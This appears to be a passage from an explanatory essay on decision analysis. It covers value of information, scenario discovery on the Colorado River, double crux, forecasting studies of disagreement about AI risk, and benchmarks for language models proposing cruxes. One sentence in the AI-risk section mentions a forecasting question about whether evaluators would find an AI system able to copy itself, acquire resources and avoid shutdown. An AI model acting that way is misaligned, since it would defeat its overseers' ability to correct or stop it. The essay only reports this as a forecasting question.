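The other model estimates erosion at three possible sites for burying Swiss nuclear waste. If the rock rises faster, erosion is more likely to expose the waste within a million years, so the rate of uplift has a large Sobol index at every site. But faster uplift raises the risk at all three sites, and Nördlich Lägern always has the lowest risk. No uncertain input in the model had any information value, so further measurement would not change the choice on this criterion, one of 13 in the real selection. Someone deciding whether to bury the waste at all would still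 need to know about the uplift, because that decision depends on how large the risk is.

Straub and colleagues also separate what research can discover from what is random. In the barrier example, knowing whether the flood will come would be worth $18 million, but no survey can establish that. Learning all three inputs exactly would be worth only about $8.3 million, so that is a fairer limit on what the city should spend on studies.

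Sobol indices do suit some decisions. If the payoff falls with the square of an error, as when an engineer must match a system's capacity to an uncertain demand, an input's first-order index is exactly its share of the value of perfect information. According to Borgonovo and colleagues, Sobol indices also suit a forecaster who reports an average and is scored on squared error, but the ranking of inputs can reverse if the forecaster reports a whole probability distribution. In their two-input example, the second input is 19% more important than the first by the variance-based measure, but about 11% less important by a score for the whole distribution.

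### How likely, and with what effect

An input that could change the choice may still deserve little attention, because the new choice may be hardly better than the old one. Felli and Hazen (1998) made this objection to the usual tests in medicine after reworking three published problems in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*. Those tests measure how close an input is to its threshold, or how likely it is to cross it, but leave out the gain from switching, so they can greatly exaggerate how sensitive a decision is.

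Information value equals the probability that learning the input changes the choice, multiplied by the average gain when it does. For the city's flood loss, that is 0.1 × 14 = 1.4. *Javelin Diagrams* proposes a version of the tornado chart that also shows the probability of a changed decision.

One input can be more likely than another to change the choice but less valuable to learn. In an invented example by Straub and colleagues, an engineer chooses among three protection systems, and the middle one looks best. Learning the typical load has a 0.37 chance of changing the choice and is worth €336,000. Learning the strength of the cheapest system has a 0.36 chance but is worth €459,000. The cheapest system's strength has no effect on losses under the middle system, so an analyst who varied the inputs only for the middle system would give the most valuable input a score of zero.

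In *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, Felli and Hazen (1999) reworked a 1987 analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. Surgery followed by radiotherapy came out best, with an expected 108 quality-adjusted weeks of additional survival. The original analysts had tested six inputs by threshold methods and judged the decision sensitive to five of them. Felli and Hazen found that perfect information about any one of the five was worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks, or about nine days. The most valuable single input to learn was the chance of disease-free survival after radiotherapy alone, which the original analysts had not listed as sensitive. Learning all the inputs together was worth about six weeks.

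Felli and Hazen had to construct the probability distributions from ranges and informal remarks in the original article, and they assumed that the inputs were independent. They also left it to the decision-maker to say how many weeks would count as material, and even nine days may matter to a patient. Still, in their comparison, a threshold test produced five false alarms, by their standard, and missed the best candidate for more research.

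### How many inputs matter in practice

Health economists calculate information values to help decide whether more research on a treatment is worthwhile, and several of their models depend on very few inputs. *Decision uncertainty and value of further research* examines a way of repairing complex aneurysms of the abdominal aorta. Perfect information about every input was worth £11.2 million over ten years. Two inputs about deaths from the operation accounted for 92% of that value, and the cost of the procedure accounted for the rest.

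*Optimal sequence of tests for the mediastinal staging* models how to test whether lung cancer has spread. The only input with an information value above 0.01 on the model's payoff scale was the specificity of an ultrasound examination after a negative CT scan, meaning how often the examination correctly clears patients whose cancer has not spread. Threshold analysis, the older method, did well here because it also ranked that input first.

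The starkest case is *Cost-Effectiveness of App-Guided Self-Management for Posttraumatic Stress*, an evaluation of a Swedish app. Perfect information about all the inputs was worth 5.4 million kronor, and perfect information about the app's effect on health care use alone was worth 4.9 million. Perfect information about its effect on patients' health was worth only 12 kronor, or about a dollar, because that effect was very unlikely to change the choice. Even at the pessimistic end of the trial's estimate, the lost health would be worth about 11,000 kronor per person at the health service's price, against estimated savings of 46,000. A patient deciding whether to use the app would still want to know its effect on health, even though that information was worth little to the health service.

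These are individual cases, not chosen to represent models in general. Value-of-information analyses are also uncommon in some areas. *Decision-analytic modeling for early health technology assessment of medical devices*, a review of early evaluations, reports extensive sensitivity analyses in all its studies but describes a value-of-information analysis in only one. Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who wrote *How to Measure Anything*, makes the broader claim that most variables in the business models he has analysed had no information value, but this is based on an unreviewed tally of his own projects.

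A low count also depends on what the modeller included. Information values can rank only the inputs in the model, so if nobody thought to include the embankment, the city's analysis would give it no score.

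## Scenario discovery when probabilities are disputed

All the city's calculations so far depend on the probability of a severe flood, which people may dispute. Suppose the city's engineers put it at 0.2, based on a century of river records, while climate scientists at the local university put it at 0.8, based on their models. Only the scientists would build the barrier. The two groups would also disagree about which surveys are worth paying for, because the value of a survey depends on the probabilities people start with.

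Planners call a situation deeply uncertain when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the payoffs. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) of RAND, an American policy research institute, developed a method for planning under these conditions that RAND's researchers call robust decision making. Planners using it ask which actions today would serve people's long-term interests. They start with a plan rather than a forecast, and look for the futures in which it would fail. Scenario discovery is the part of the method that identifies a few conditions that describe those futures.

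### Regret and robustness

The regret of an option is the gap between its payoff and the payoff of the best option under the same facts:

regret(*a*, *s*) = maxₐ′ *u*(*a*′, *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*)

If a severe flood comes, a city without a barrier loses $100 million when it could have spent $40 million on one, so its regret is $60 million. If no flood comes, a city that built the barrier has a regret of $40 million. A plan is robust if it does acceptably well across a wide range of plausible futures. Analysts measure robustness in several ways, such as counting the futures in which the plan meets its goals or checking that its regret is never large.

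One rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The city would then build, because 40 is less than 60, and nobody would have to name a probability. But the rule isn't neutral. With these two options, it gives the same answer as assuming a probability of 0.5, and engineers who believe the probability is 0.2 have no reason to accept that.

A better plan can do more than a new rule to settle the dispute. For example, the city could lay foundations now for $10 million, then finish the barrier for another $35 million if the river's peak flow starts to rise.

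| Plan | Regret if there is a severe flood | Regret if there is none | Lowest expected cost if the probability of flooding is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 40 | above 0.86 |
| Do not build | 60 | 0 | below 0.15 |
| Foundations now, the rest if needed | 5 | 10 | 0.15 to 0.86 |

The engineers and the scientists can both support the third plan, even though they still disagree about the flood. But the flood might come before the city finishes the barrier, in which case the city would lose $100 million despite having paid for the foundations. Before adopting the plan, the city should find out under what conditions that would happen.

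### From a thousand runs to two conditions

*A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* (Lempert, Groves and colleagues, 2006) describes the method as a cycle. The planners agree on their goals, their options, the facts they are unsure of, and a model that connects these. They pick a candidate plan and run the model in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain facts. They mark the runs in which the plan fails and look for conditions that the failures share. Then they revise the plan to cope with those conditions, work out how much worse the revised plan would do in the other futures, and run the model again.

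Planners had used scenarios long before this, but they usually wrote them by hand. *Scenario discovery* (2025), a university lecture on the method, lists some advantages of scenarios, such as making it easier to think about inconvenient futures, but warns that people often see the choice of scenarios as arbitrary or biased. In *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, a study of California's water supply, Groves and Lempert (2007) instead searched the results of many simulations for the scenarios that mattered most to the decision.

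The usual search technique is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. Suppose the city runs its phased plan through 1,000 simulated futures, and in 200 of them the flood arrives before the barrier is finished. The futures differ in three ways. The river's peak flow rises by anything from 0 to 40%, finishing the barrier takes from one to six years, and silt raises the river bed by up to two metres. Each run is a point in a space with three dimensions, one for each uncertain input. PRIM looks for a box in this space that contains many failures and few successes:

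1. Start with a box that contains all 1,000 runs, of which 20% are failures.
2. Mark off a thin slice at each end of each input. With three inputs, this gives six slices. If the analyst has set the thickness to 10%, each slice contains 100 runs.
3. Remove the slice that leaves the highest share of failures in the box. For example, if the 100 runs with the smallest rise in flow include only two failures, removing them leaves 198 failures in 900 runs, or 22%.
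4. Repeat this with the runs that are left, until the box reaches a minimum size.
5. Try putting thin slices back, and keep any that raise the share of failures.
6. Set aside the runs in the finished box and search the others for a second box.

The method is called "patient" because each cut is small. Getting from 1,000 runs to 185 takes about sixteen cuts of 10%, so one poor early cut does little damage. A method that halved the data each time would have 125 runs left after three cuts.

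Suppose the city ends up with a box containing every run in which peak flow rises by more than 22% and the barrier takes more than four years to finish. Of these 180 runs, 150 are failures.

### How good is a box?

In 2010, Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert proposed three measures of quality. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, here 150 of 200, or 75%. Density is the share of runs in the box that are failures, here 150 of 180, or 83%. Interpretability is how easily people can understand the result, which depends on how many boxes there are and how many conditions define each one.

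Improving one of these measures usually makes another worse. The city might have had a choice between these boxes:

| Conditions | Runs in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 450 | 180 | 90% | 40% |
| Flow and building time | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Flow, building time and silt | 100 | 96 | 48% | 96% |

The first box is the easiest to explain, but the plan succeeds in most of the futures it contains. The plan fails in nearly all the futures in the third box, but that box leaves out more than half of all the failures. PRIM produces a series of such boxes, and a person has to choose among them.

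*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to the free software library EMA Workbench, shows how far the search can go if nobody stops it early. Its example began with 882 runs, 89 of them cases of interest. The final box contained 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so its density was 100%. But its coverage, the share of all cases of interest that it captured, was only 51%, and it took six conditions to define.

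Few people could keep six conditions in mind while comparing plans. Bryant and Lempert suggested aiming for three or four boxes with two or three conditions each, and published boxes tend to be about that simple. This is weak evidence that plans fail for only two or three reasons, because analysts prefer simple boxes and accept lower coverage or density to get them. A briefing that gives the two conditions should therefore also give the coverage, so that the city knows a quarter of the failures happen under other conditions.

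Density is also easy to mistake for a probability. The city spread its 1,000 runs evenly over the ranges of the inputs, although nobody thinks all those futures are equally likely. A density of 83% means that the plan fails in 83% of the combinations tried inside the box. It doesn't measure how likely the river is to end up in those conditions.

The city can now bring probabilities back in, and it needs much less agreement about them. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes the purpose of scenario discovery as helping decision-makers to hedge, or protect a plan against the conditions that would make it fail. Suppose the city could order steel in advance for $3 million, which would speed up construction and save an average of $50 million in the futures inside the box. The order is worth placing if the probability of those futures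 is above 6%, so people who put it at 10% and people who put it at 60% can agree to order the steel.

### The Colorado River

One of the largest applications concerns the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people in the western United States. A 1922 compact divides 15 million acre-feet of water a year equally between four Upper Basin states and three Lower Basin states. An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres. Smith, Zagona and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning*, regard the basin as a case of deep uncertainty because its drought has been unexpectedly long and severe, projections of flow and demand vary widely, and the people involved have different priorities.

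In 2010 the seven states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river with them, began a study of the next fifty years. RAND contributed the vulnerability analysis, which it describes in *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River*. The study combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules, making 23,508 futures. Some sequences came from historical records and evidence of earlier climates, and others from climate models. For each future, Reclamation's model simulated the river and its twelve reservoirs month by month from 2012 to 2060.

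The first plan to go through the simulations was the existing way of managing the river. For the Lower Basin, the plan failed if the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, fell below an elevation of 1,000 feet. Scenario discovery reduced the futures in which the Lower Basin was vulnerable to two conditions:

- the river's long-term average flow is below 15 million acre-feet a year, and
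- at least one eight-year drought has an average flow below 13 million.

The researchers named this scenario Low Historical Supply because the river had already gone through such conditions. They also worked out what climate would produce those conditions. In the projections, which were all at least 2°F warmer, the Lower Basin was vulnerable if precipitation was less than 105% of its historical average. So even slightly more rain and snow than in the past might not be enough to protect it.

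These two conditions are a useful summary of 23,508 simulations because a water manager can compare them with river measurements without judging which climate model is right.

The participants then assembled four portfolios of measures, such as water conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. One portfolio emphasised reliable supply and another the environment. A third contained every measure in either of these, and the fourth only the measures they had in common. Each year in the simulations, a manager checked the levels of the two largest reservoirs and the flow over the previous five years, and introduced the portfolio's next measure when these fell below set values. The same portfolio therefore led to different spending in different futures.

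Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*, report that urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination were consistently effective. Planners could delay costlier or more disputed measures, such as ocean desalination, until conditions required more investment. In 2013 Reclamation and the states set up working groups on urban conservation, agricultural conservation, and environmental and recreational flows. Bloom later added a model of how planners might revise their beliefs about the river as they observed it, so that they could choose better thresholds for acting.

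The study correctly identified low supply as a danger, but the states still did not agree on a response. KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026) reports that storage in the two largest reservoirs fell in the summer of 2026 to its lowest level since 1957. The states had missed a February deadline to agree on new rules. Under the government's preferred plan, the Lower Basin could face compulsory cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet, while the Upper Basin had voluntary targets totalling 0.2 million.

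On 21 August the Interior Department, Reclamation's parent agency, adopted its own framework, which requires the Lower Basin to use 1.25 million acre-feet less than normal in both 2027 and 2028. Nevada sued three days later, arguing in part that the department had not considered a reasonable range of alternatives, according to National Law Review's *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026).

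The 2012 study was not meant to divide up the cuts, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of scenario discovery. It does suggest that the method helps most with identifying the conditions that cause trouble. All seven states can accept that the system is in trouble below a certain flow, even if they disagree about what the flow will be. But that doesn't settle whether Arizona or Colorado should go without water, and a plan with low regret for the basin as a whole can still be terrible for one state.

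### What a box can miss

A box can capture a combination that one-at-a-time tests would miss, such as the two findings that together, but not separately, justified building the barrier. The box needs only one condition for each finding.

PRIM does worse when one input can make up for another. Suppose a barrier fails when rain and snowmelt together exceed its capacity. It can fail with heavy rain and moderate snowmelt, or the other way round. On a chart of rain against snowmelt, the failures fill a triangle in the corner, which PRIM's rectangular boxes fit badly. If the runs are evenly spread, the largest box that contains only failures covers half of them, and the smallest box that contains all the failures also contains an equal number of successes.

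One remedy is to rotate the axes before the search, so that a single new axis represents a mixture of rain and snowmelt. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, studied results from algorithms that look for such mixtures and from others that look for clusters. A mixture of rain and snowmelt is easy to interpret as the total water entering the river, but hardly anyone would understand a mixture of building time and silt, even though it would also fit on one line of a briefing.

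If a plan fails in twenty unrelated ways, each needs its own box, and the analyst must either report a long list or leave out most of the failures. The result may also depend on which futures the analyst happened to simulate, so some researchers test for consistency by checking whether the search finds much the same box in a fresh set of runs.

More model runs cannot correct for the planners' initial choices about which facts to treat as uncertain, which plans to test and how to define failure. The Colorado study shows how much the definition of failure matters. The Upper Basin's goal was to keep the ten-year average flow to the Lower Basin at or above 7.5 million acre-feet a year. Judged by that goal, the same 23,508 futures yielded a different scenario from the Lower Basin's. This scenario, Declining Supply, had flow patterns that occurred only in projections of the future. Someone who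 had heard only about the Lower Basin's scenario could have thought that the historical record already contained the river's worst conditions.

The public can sometimes help choose plans. While preparing the new rules for the Colorado, Reclamation released an online tool that let people design their own operating policies and see how they performed across many futures. This lets people examine more plans, though the agency still decides which ones to consider formally.

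### Scenarios and human choices

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment on whether scenarios change what people choose. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery that had several goals and a very uncertain future. They all used a computer tool to explore a large set of strategies, but the tool presented the uncertainty as scenarios to some participants and as a forecast to others.

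The two groups explored the strategies in similar ways but chose differently. The group that saw scenarios was more likely to recommend strategies that performed well across the full range of futures. The researchers think this was largely because that group paid more attention to the worst cases.

This is good evidence that the form of an explanation can affect a decision even when people look through the options in much the same way. It is weaker evidence that scenarios improve decisions, because a robust strategy is not always the best one. If the probability of a severe flood were 0.1, the city's best choice would be to build nothing, at an expected cost of $10 million, compared with $13.5 million for the phased plan. Scenarios that led the city to choose the phased plan would have made it more cautious but raised its expected cost by $3.5 million.

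## Finding the cruxes of a disagreement or a forecast

The phased plan lets the city act while its engineers and the climate scientists still disagree about the flood. The city could also try to find out why they disagree. Their probabilities are so far apart that they probably disagree about some facts about the river. If they can find a fact that would change both groups' estimates, and then check it, the city may not have to plan around the dispute.

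### Double crux

Double crux is a procedure for two people who disagree. Duncan Sabien described it in 2017 for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. In his example, two people disagree about whether middle-school students should wear uniforms. They look for a second statement that they also disagree about, and that would change either person's mind about uniforms if that person turned out to be wrong about it. The second statement might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes.

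The procedure has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Make it specific by defining the terms and choosing a test case. Where possible, discuss what to do instead of what is true.
3. Look for cruxes. Each person lists their own and compares lists with the other, or they search together by saying what would make them stop believing.
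4. Imagine that the candidate has turned out each way, and notice any reluctance to change sides.
5. Repeat, if necessary with the new statement as the disagreement, until there is something to look up or test.

Sabien counts finding the second statement as progress even before anyone has checked it. Both people now agree that students should wear uniforms if the statement is true and should not if it is false. The main gain is that this statement should be easier to check than the original claim about uniforms.

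In the city's case, suppose layers of mud on the valley floor would show whether the river's floods grew larger in past warm periods. The scientists are fairly sure the floods did, and the engineers are fairly sure they did not.

| | Engineers | Scientists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the mud shows larger floods | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Probability of a severe flood, before the study | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
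| The same, if the mud shows larger floods | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| The same, if it does not | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

Either result cuts the gap between the two groups' flood estimates from 0.6 to 0.2. One result puts both estimates above the 0.4 threshold for building the barrier, and the other puts both below it. Either way, the groups would agree on whether to build, even though their estimates would still differ.

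This works only because the two groups expect different results. As with any survey, the estimates a group might hold afterward have to average to its original one, so if both groups gave larger floods the same probability, they would still be at least 0.6 apart on average after the study.

Sabien admits that people often cannot find a single crux. Someone may have eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough. If she accepts all eight, she would change her mind only after losing four of them, and there are 70 possible sets of four. On the strict definition she has no crux, although her belief clearly depends on those reasons. Sabien advises people in this position to say so and carry on as best they can.

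His evidence for double crux is thin. It comes from CFAR's experience with the procedure, and he asked readers to send anecdotes about their own attempts. When the procedure helps, it may be mainly because it gives people something to do other than try to win.

### Twenty-two people and the risk from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a much more thorough search for cruxes in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how FRI recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts in the field. The eleven "skeptics" were two experts and nine superforecasters, generalists with unusually good forecasting records.

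Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these small changes owed little to the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

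The participants also proposed questions, most of which would have an answer by 2030. To score a question, the researchers needed three probabilities from each person: that the answer would be yes, that catastrophe would follow a yes, and that catastrophe would follow a no. From these they calculated how much the answer should change that person's belief. They call this the value of information, although it measures belief instead of payoff, and they express it as a percentage of the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Suppose someone who gives catastrophe a 25% chance thinks a question has a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower her forecast to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. That question scores about 5%. At least half the participants in each group had a question that scored 5–10% or more.

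A separate score measured how much the answer to a question should narrow the gap between two people who disagree. One of the highest-scoring questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A yes would worry the skeptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, and a no would reassure the concerned group. But the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

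The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggests it may be normal that no single question can be expected to close most of a large gap. If one could, the two sides would probably already disagree less. The mud layers show that exceptions are possible, but they may be rare among people who have argued for weeks. FRI did not ask how the answers to several questions would combine, so a set of them might close more of the gap than any one could.

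The questions that mattered most to the concerned group were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and about AI systems caught seeking power. Much of the disagreement was about timing. When asked about a broader range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a median probability of 40% and the skeptics 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450, a date too distant for events before 2030 to reveal much about.

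One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. This makes sense, because people whose judgement you trust probably changed their minds for a reason. But a minister who heard only that they had changed their minds would learn nothing about AI, so a question can score very well without explaining anything.

A gap between forecasts also may not matter to a decision. One skeptic thought that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. A minister considering a policy with a threshold below 1% would not need to know which of those two figures was right. The median skeptic's 0.12% might fall below some thresholds, but the scores measured changes in belief without reference to any particular policy.

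Scientists who collaborate with their opponents seldom convert each other. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried such collaborations, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted and 24% that they had not. Another 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated, often because both theories had become more precise but neither had won.

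### Interviews that produce better questions

FRI also tried to find informative questions without bringing opponents together. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would shift that probability significantly. An event could depend on an earlier one, so the answers formed a tree.

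The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecasts of extinction would change depending on whether it happened. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative.

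The popular questions are easy to beat, because people often choose them because they are interesting, not for what they reveal about extinction. The method also took more than twenty interviews and much question-writing, and only eight people did the rating. Those eight had to say, often quickly, how they would revise a tiny probability after an event decades away. Nobody will know whether they would do so until the events happen or fail to happen.

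### Scoring a crux by its effect on a market

Prediction markets let researchers measure changes of belief instead of asking people to predict them. People bet on an event, and the price of a contract that pays $1 if it happens serves as a probability. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) used such prices to score cruxes that language models had proposed.

Dai and colleagues took 293 questions from Polymarket, a large prediction market, and chose a 30-day period for each. A model read up to ten news articles from before that period and proposed one yes-or-no question that would be answered during it. Another model later worked out the answer and when it became known. The researchers then compared the average market price in the 24 hours before that moment with the average in the 24 hours after. A proposed question with no clear answer scored zero.

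Ideally, they would have calculated how much each answer could be expected to reduce uncertainty, in bits. That calculation needs the price after a yes and the price after a no, and only one of them ever happens. Dai and colleagues got round this with a score that needs only the price before, *p*, and the price after, *p*′:

score = *p*′ log₂(*p*′/*p*) + (1 − *p*′) log₂((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The earlier embankment survey, which starts from a probability of 0.3, shows why it works.

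| Result | Chance | Fall in uncertainty (bits) | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability rises to 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.090 | 0.277 |
| Probability falls to 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.412 | 0.168 |
| Average | | 0.212 | 0.212 |

The two averages agree, so the average score over many markets is a fair estimate of the average reduction in uncertainty, even though each market shows only one result. Dai and colleagues could have used the fall in uncertainty directly, but it is negative whenever news makes an outcome less certain, and they expect it to be noisier when prices move only a little. With either measure, the method can rate a model over many cruxes but cannot give the true value of a single crux.

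The best of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits. A moment chosen at random scored 0.007, because prices always move a little. The moment with the largest move in each period, which nobody could have known in advance, scored 0.129. For a market that starts at 50%, these scores correspond to moves to about 57%, 55% and 71%, respectively.

Only three of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, did significantly better than random timing, and the tests did not adjust for the number of models. More capable models tended to score higher, so newer ones may well do better.

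The wording of a crux can greatly affect its score, as it did for a market on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by 31 December. Claude Opus 4.6's question was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek V3.1's was whether they would both arrest and charge one. Police arrested two suspects on 25 October, the market moved sharply, and the first question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already taken the arrests into account, and the second question scored 0.002. The benchmark therefore gives higher scores to questions about the moment when the news arrives. Such questions are useful to someone deciding when to look again, but the higher score doesn't show that the arrests explain the outcome better than the charges do.

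The market may also have moved because other news arrived in the same two days, or the price may have drifted for reasons unrelated to the crux. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this, and their comparison with random timing accounts for ordinary drift but not for other news that arrived with the answer. Many of GPT-5.4's high-scoring questions were about announcements or statements of intent, which can coincide with a market move without being strong evidence.

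As a further check, the researchers gave three other models each crux and its eventual answer, then asked them to forecast the original question. With the cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, the average squared error of their forecasts fell from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped only modestly, although its market score was almost as high as Claude's. The forecasters were all language models, so the test doesn't show whether the cruxes would help a person.

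### Reading cruxes off many forecasts

A user who asks a language model for a forecast may want to know what that forecast depends on. The easiest way to find out is to ask the model. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this works by comparing the model's answer with what its forecasts actually disagreed about.

Researchers generated many rollouts for each question, where a rollout is one complete answer with its reasoning. They then gave a model two rollouts at a time and asked it for factual questions that the two answered differently. They defined a crux as a question that the rollouts answer differently and whose answer may have changed the conclusion. For example, if every rollout contains the same assessment of an airline's cash, the cash is not a crux of the bankruptcy forecast.

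The main test used 59 games in an American college basketball tournament. The researchers prepared three scouting reports on each team. Each rollout read one report per team, so each game had nine rollouts, or 36 pairs of rollouts. The model that predicted the cruxes in advance read all the reports. The other test used 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, with about 30 rollouts each. These rollouts searched the web, while the model predicting the cruxes received only the question.

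The same crux came up repeatedly in different words, so the researchers had to group the paraphrases. Checking every possible match takes about 13,000 comparisons per game, and doubling the number of rollouts would multiply that by about eighteen. They made this practical by using a small model that only scores how well two texts match, which takes an estimated 1/86 of the computation a language model would need to judge the matches.

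To compare two lists of cruxes, they pooled them, grouped the cruxes that meant the same thing, and calculated the share of groups that contained cruxes from both lists. They then shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from and calculated the share again. If the two lists were random samples of the same cruxes, they should overlap about as much as the shuffled lists do.

| Forecasts | Cruxes compared with those from many rollouts | Overlap | Overlap after shuffling |
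|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | Named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Basketball | From one rollout | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus | Named in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Metaculus | From one rollout | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The cruxes a model named in advance did worse than the shuffled lists in both tests. This means that the cruxes it predicted were systematically different from the points on which its forecasts differed. Before the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, the model named the question "Does free-throw performance become a decisive factor?", but its rollouts differed on things like whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The result does not mean that the model would have done better to name questions at random.

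Missing information may explain some of the gap on Metaculus, where the predictor had no search results, but it can't explain the gap in basketball. Vagueness doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either, because the overlap stayed at about 17% when the researchers asked for more specific cruxes. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also showed a gap in the same direction. The size of the gap is less certain, since on Metaculus it changed by about ten points when the researchers sampled the predicted cruxes a second time.

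Identifying cruxes from a single rollout worked better but missed many. In basketball, a single rollout captured 28.6% of the cruxes that many rollouts revealed, compared with 37.8% for a random sample of the same size. On Metaculus, a single rollout did about as well as a random sample.

In basketball, more rollouts kept turning up new cruxes. Two rollouts gave about 4 distinct cruxes and nine gave 28, with no sign of levelling off. A briefing that covered all 28 for one game would be long. On Metaculus, the number settled at about 5. These counts depend partly on how the cruxes are grouped, and on Metaculus some smaller sets of rollouts produced more distinct cruxes than the full set of twelve.

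Many of the 28 cruxes may not matter. Reber and colleagues count every crux equally, so a disagreement about 23 turnovers counts as much as one that would reverse the forecast. They have not tested whether the gap would remain if they weighted each crux by the value of resolving it. Plans and reports have no single number to compare across rollouts, so it is unclear how to find their cruxes. It is also unclear whether the cruxes would help a person forecast or decide better.

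### One word, several meanings

These researchers all look for cruxes, but they would give the city different lists. Suppose everyone assumes that the upstream embankment is sound, and every rollout is based on that assumption, but a weak embankment would justify building the barrier.

| Who uses it | What counts as a crux | Does the embankment count? |
|---|---|---|
| CFAR | A statement two people disagree about, which would change either one's mind | No, because nobody disagrees |
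| FRI and Dai and colleagues | A question whose answer should move a probability | Yes, if an inspection might find a weakness |
| Reber and colleagues | A question on which rollouts take different sides and whose answer may have changed the conclusion | No, because the rollouts agree |
| A decision-maker | A question whose answer, had it been different, would have changed the decision | Yes |

An assumption that everyone shares can be the most dangerous one, and neither double crux nor a comparison of rollouts will reveal it. The probability-based definition can identify it if somebody thinks to ask about it. But that definition also counts questions like the snow survey's as cruxes, even though the answer would change the city's estimate of the flood without changing what it should do. An adviser who uses any of these methods still has to check whether each crux could change the decision,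 and look separately for assumptions that nobody has questioned.

### Judgements that nobody can explain

Finding cruxes assumes that people can say what their conclusions depend on, which may not be true of much expert judgement. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, searched through possible moves and used a neural network to judge the resulting positions. Anyone can print out the moves it searched, but no short list of reasons would reproduce the network's judgement, which drew on an enormous number of games. A human grandmaster's sense that a position is bad may be similarly hard to reduce to a few reasons.

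Asking experts for their cruxes could do harm if they can't explain their judgement. Imagine that an engineer who has inspected embankments for thirty years thinks a city's embankment will fail, but can't say why. When pressed for a reason, she mentions some cracks near the top, and a colleague shows that they are harmless. If she still thinks the embankment will fail, the cracks were never her crux. But she might give in because she can't defend her view, and the city may then lose a sound judgement.

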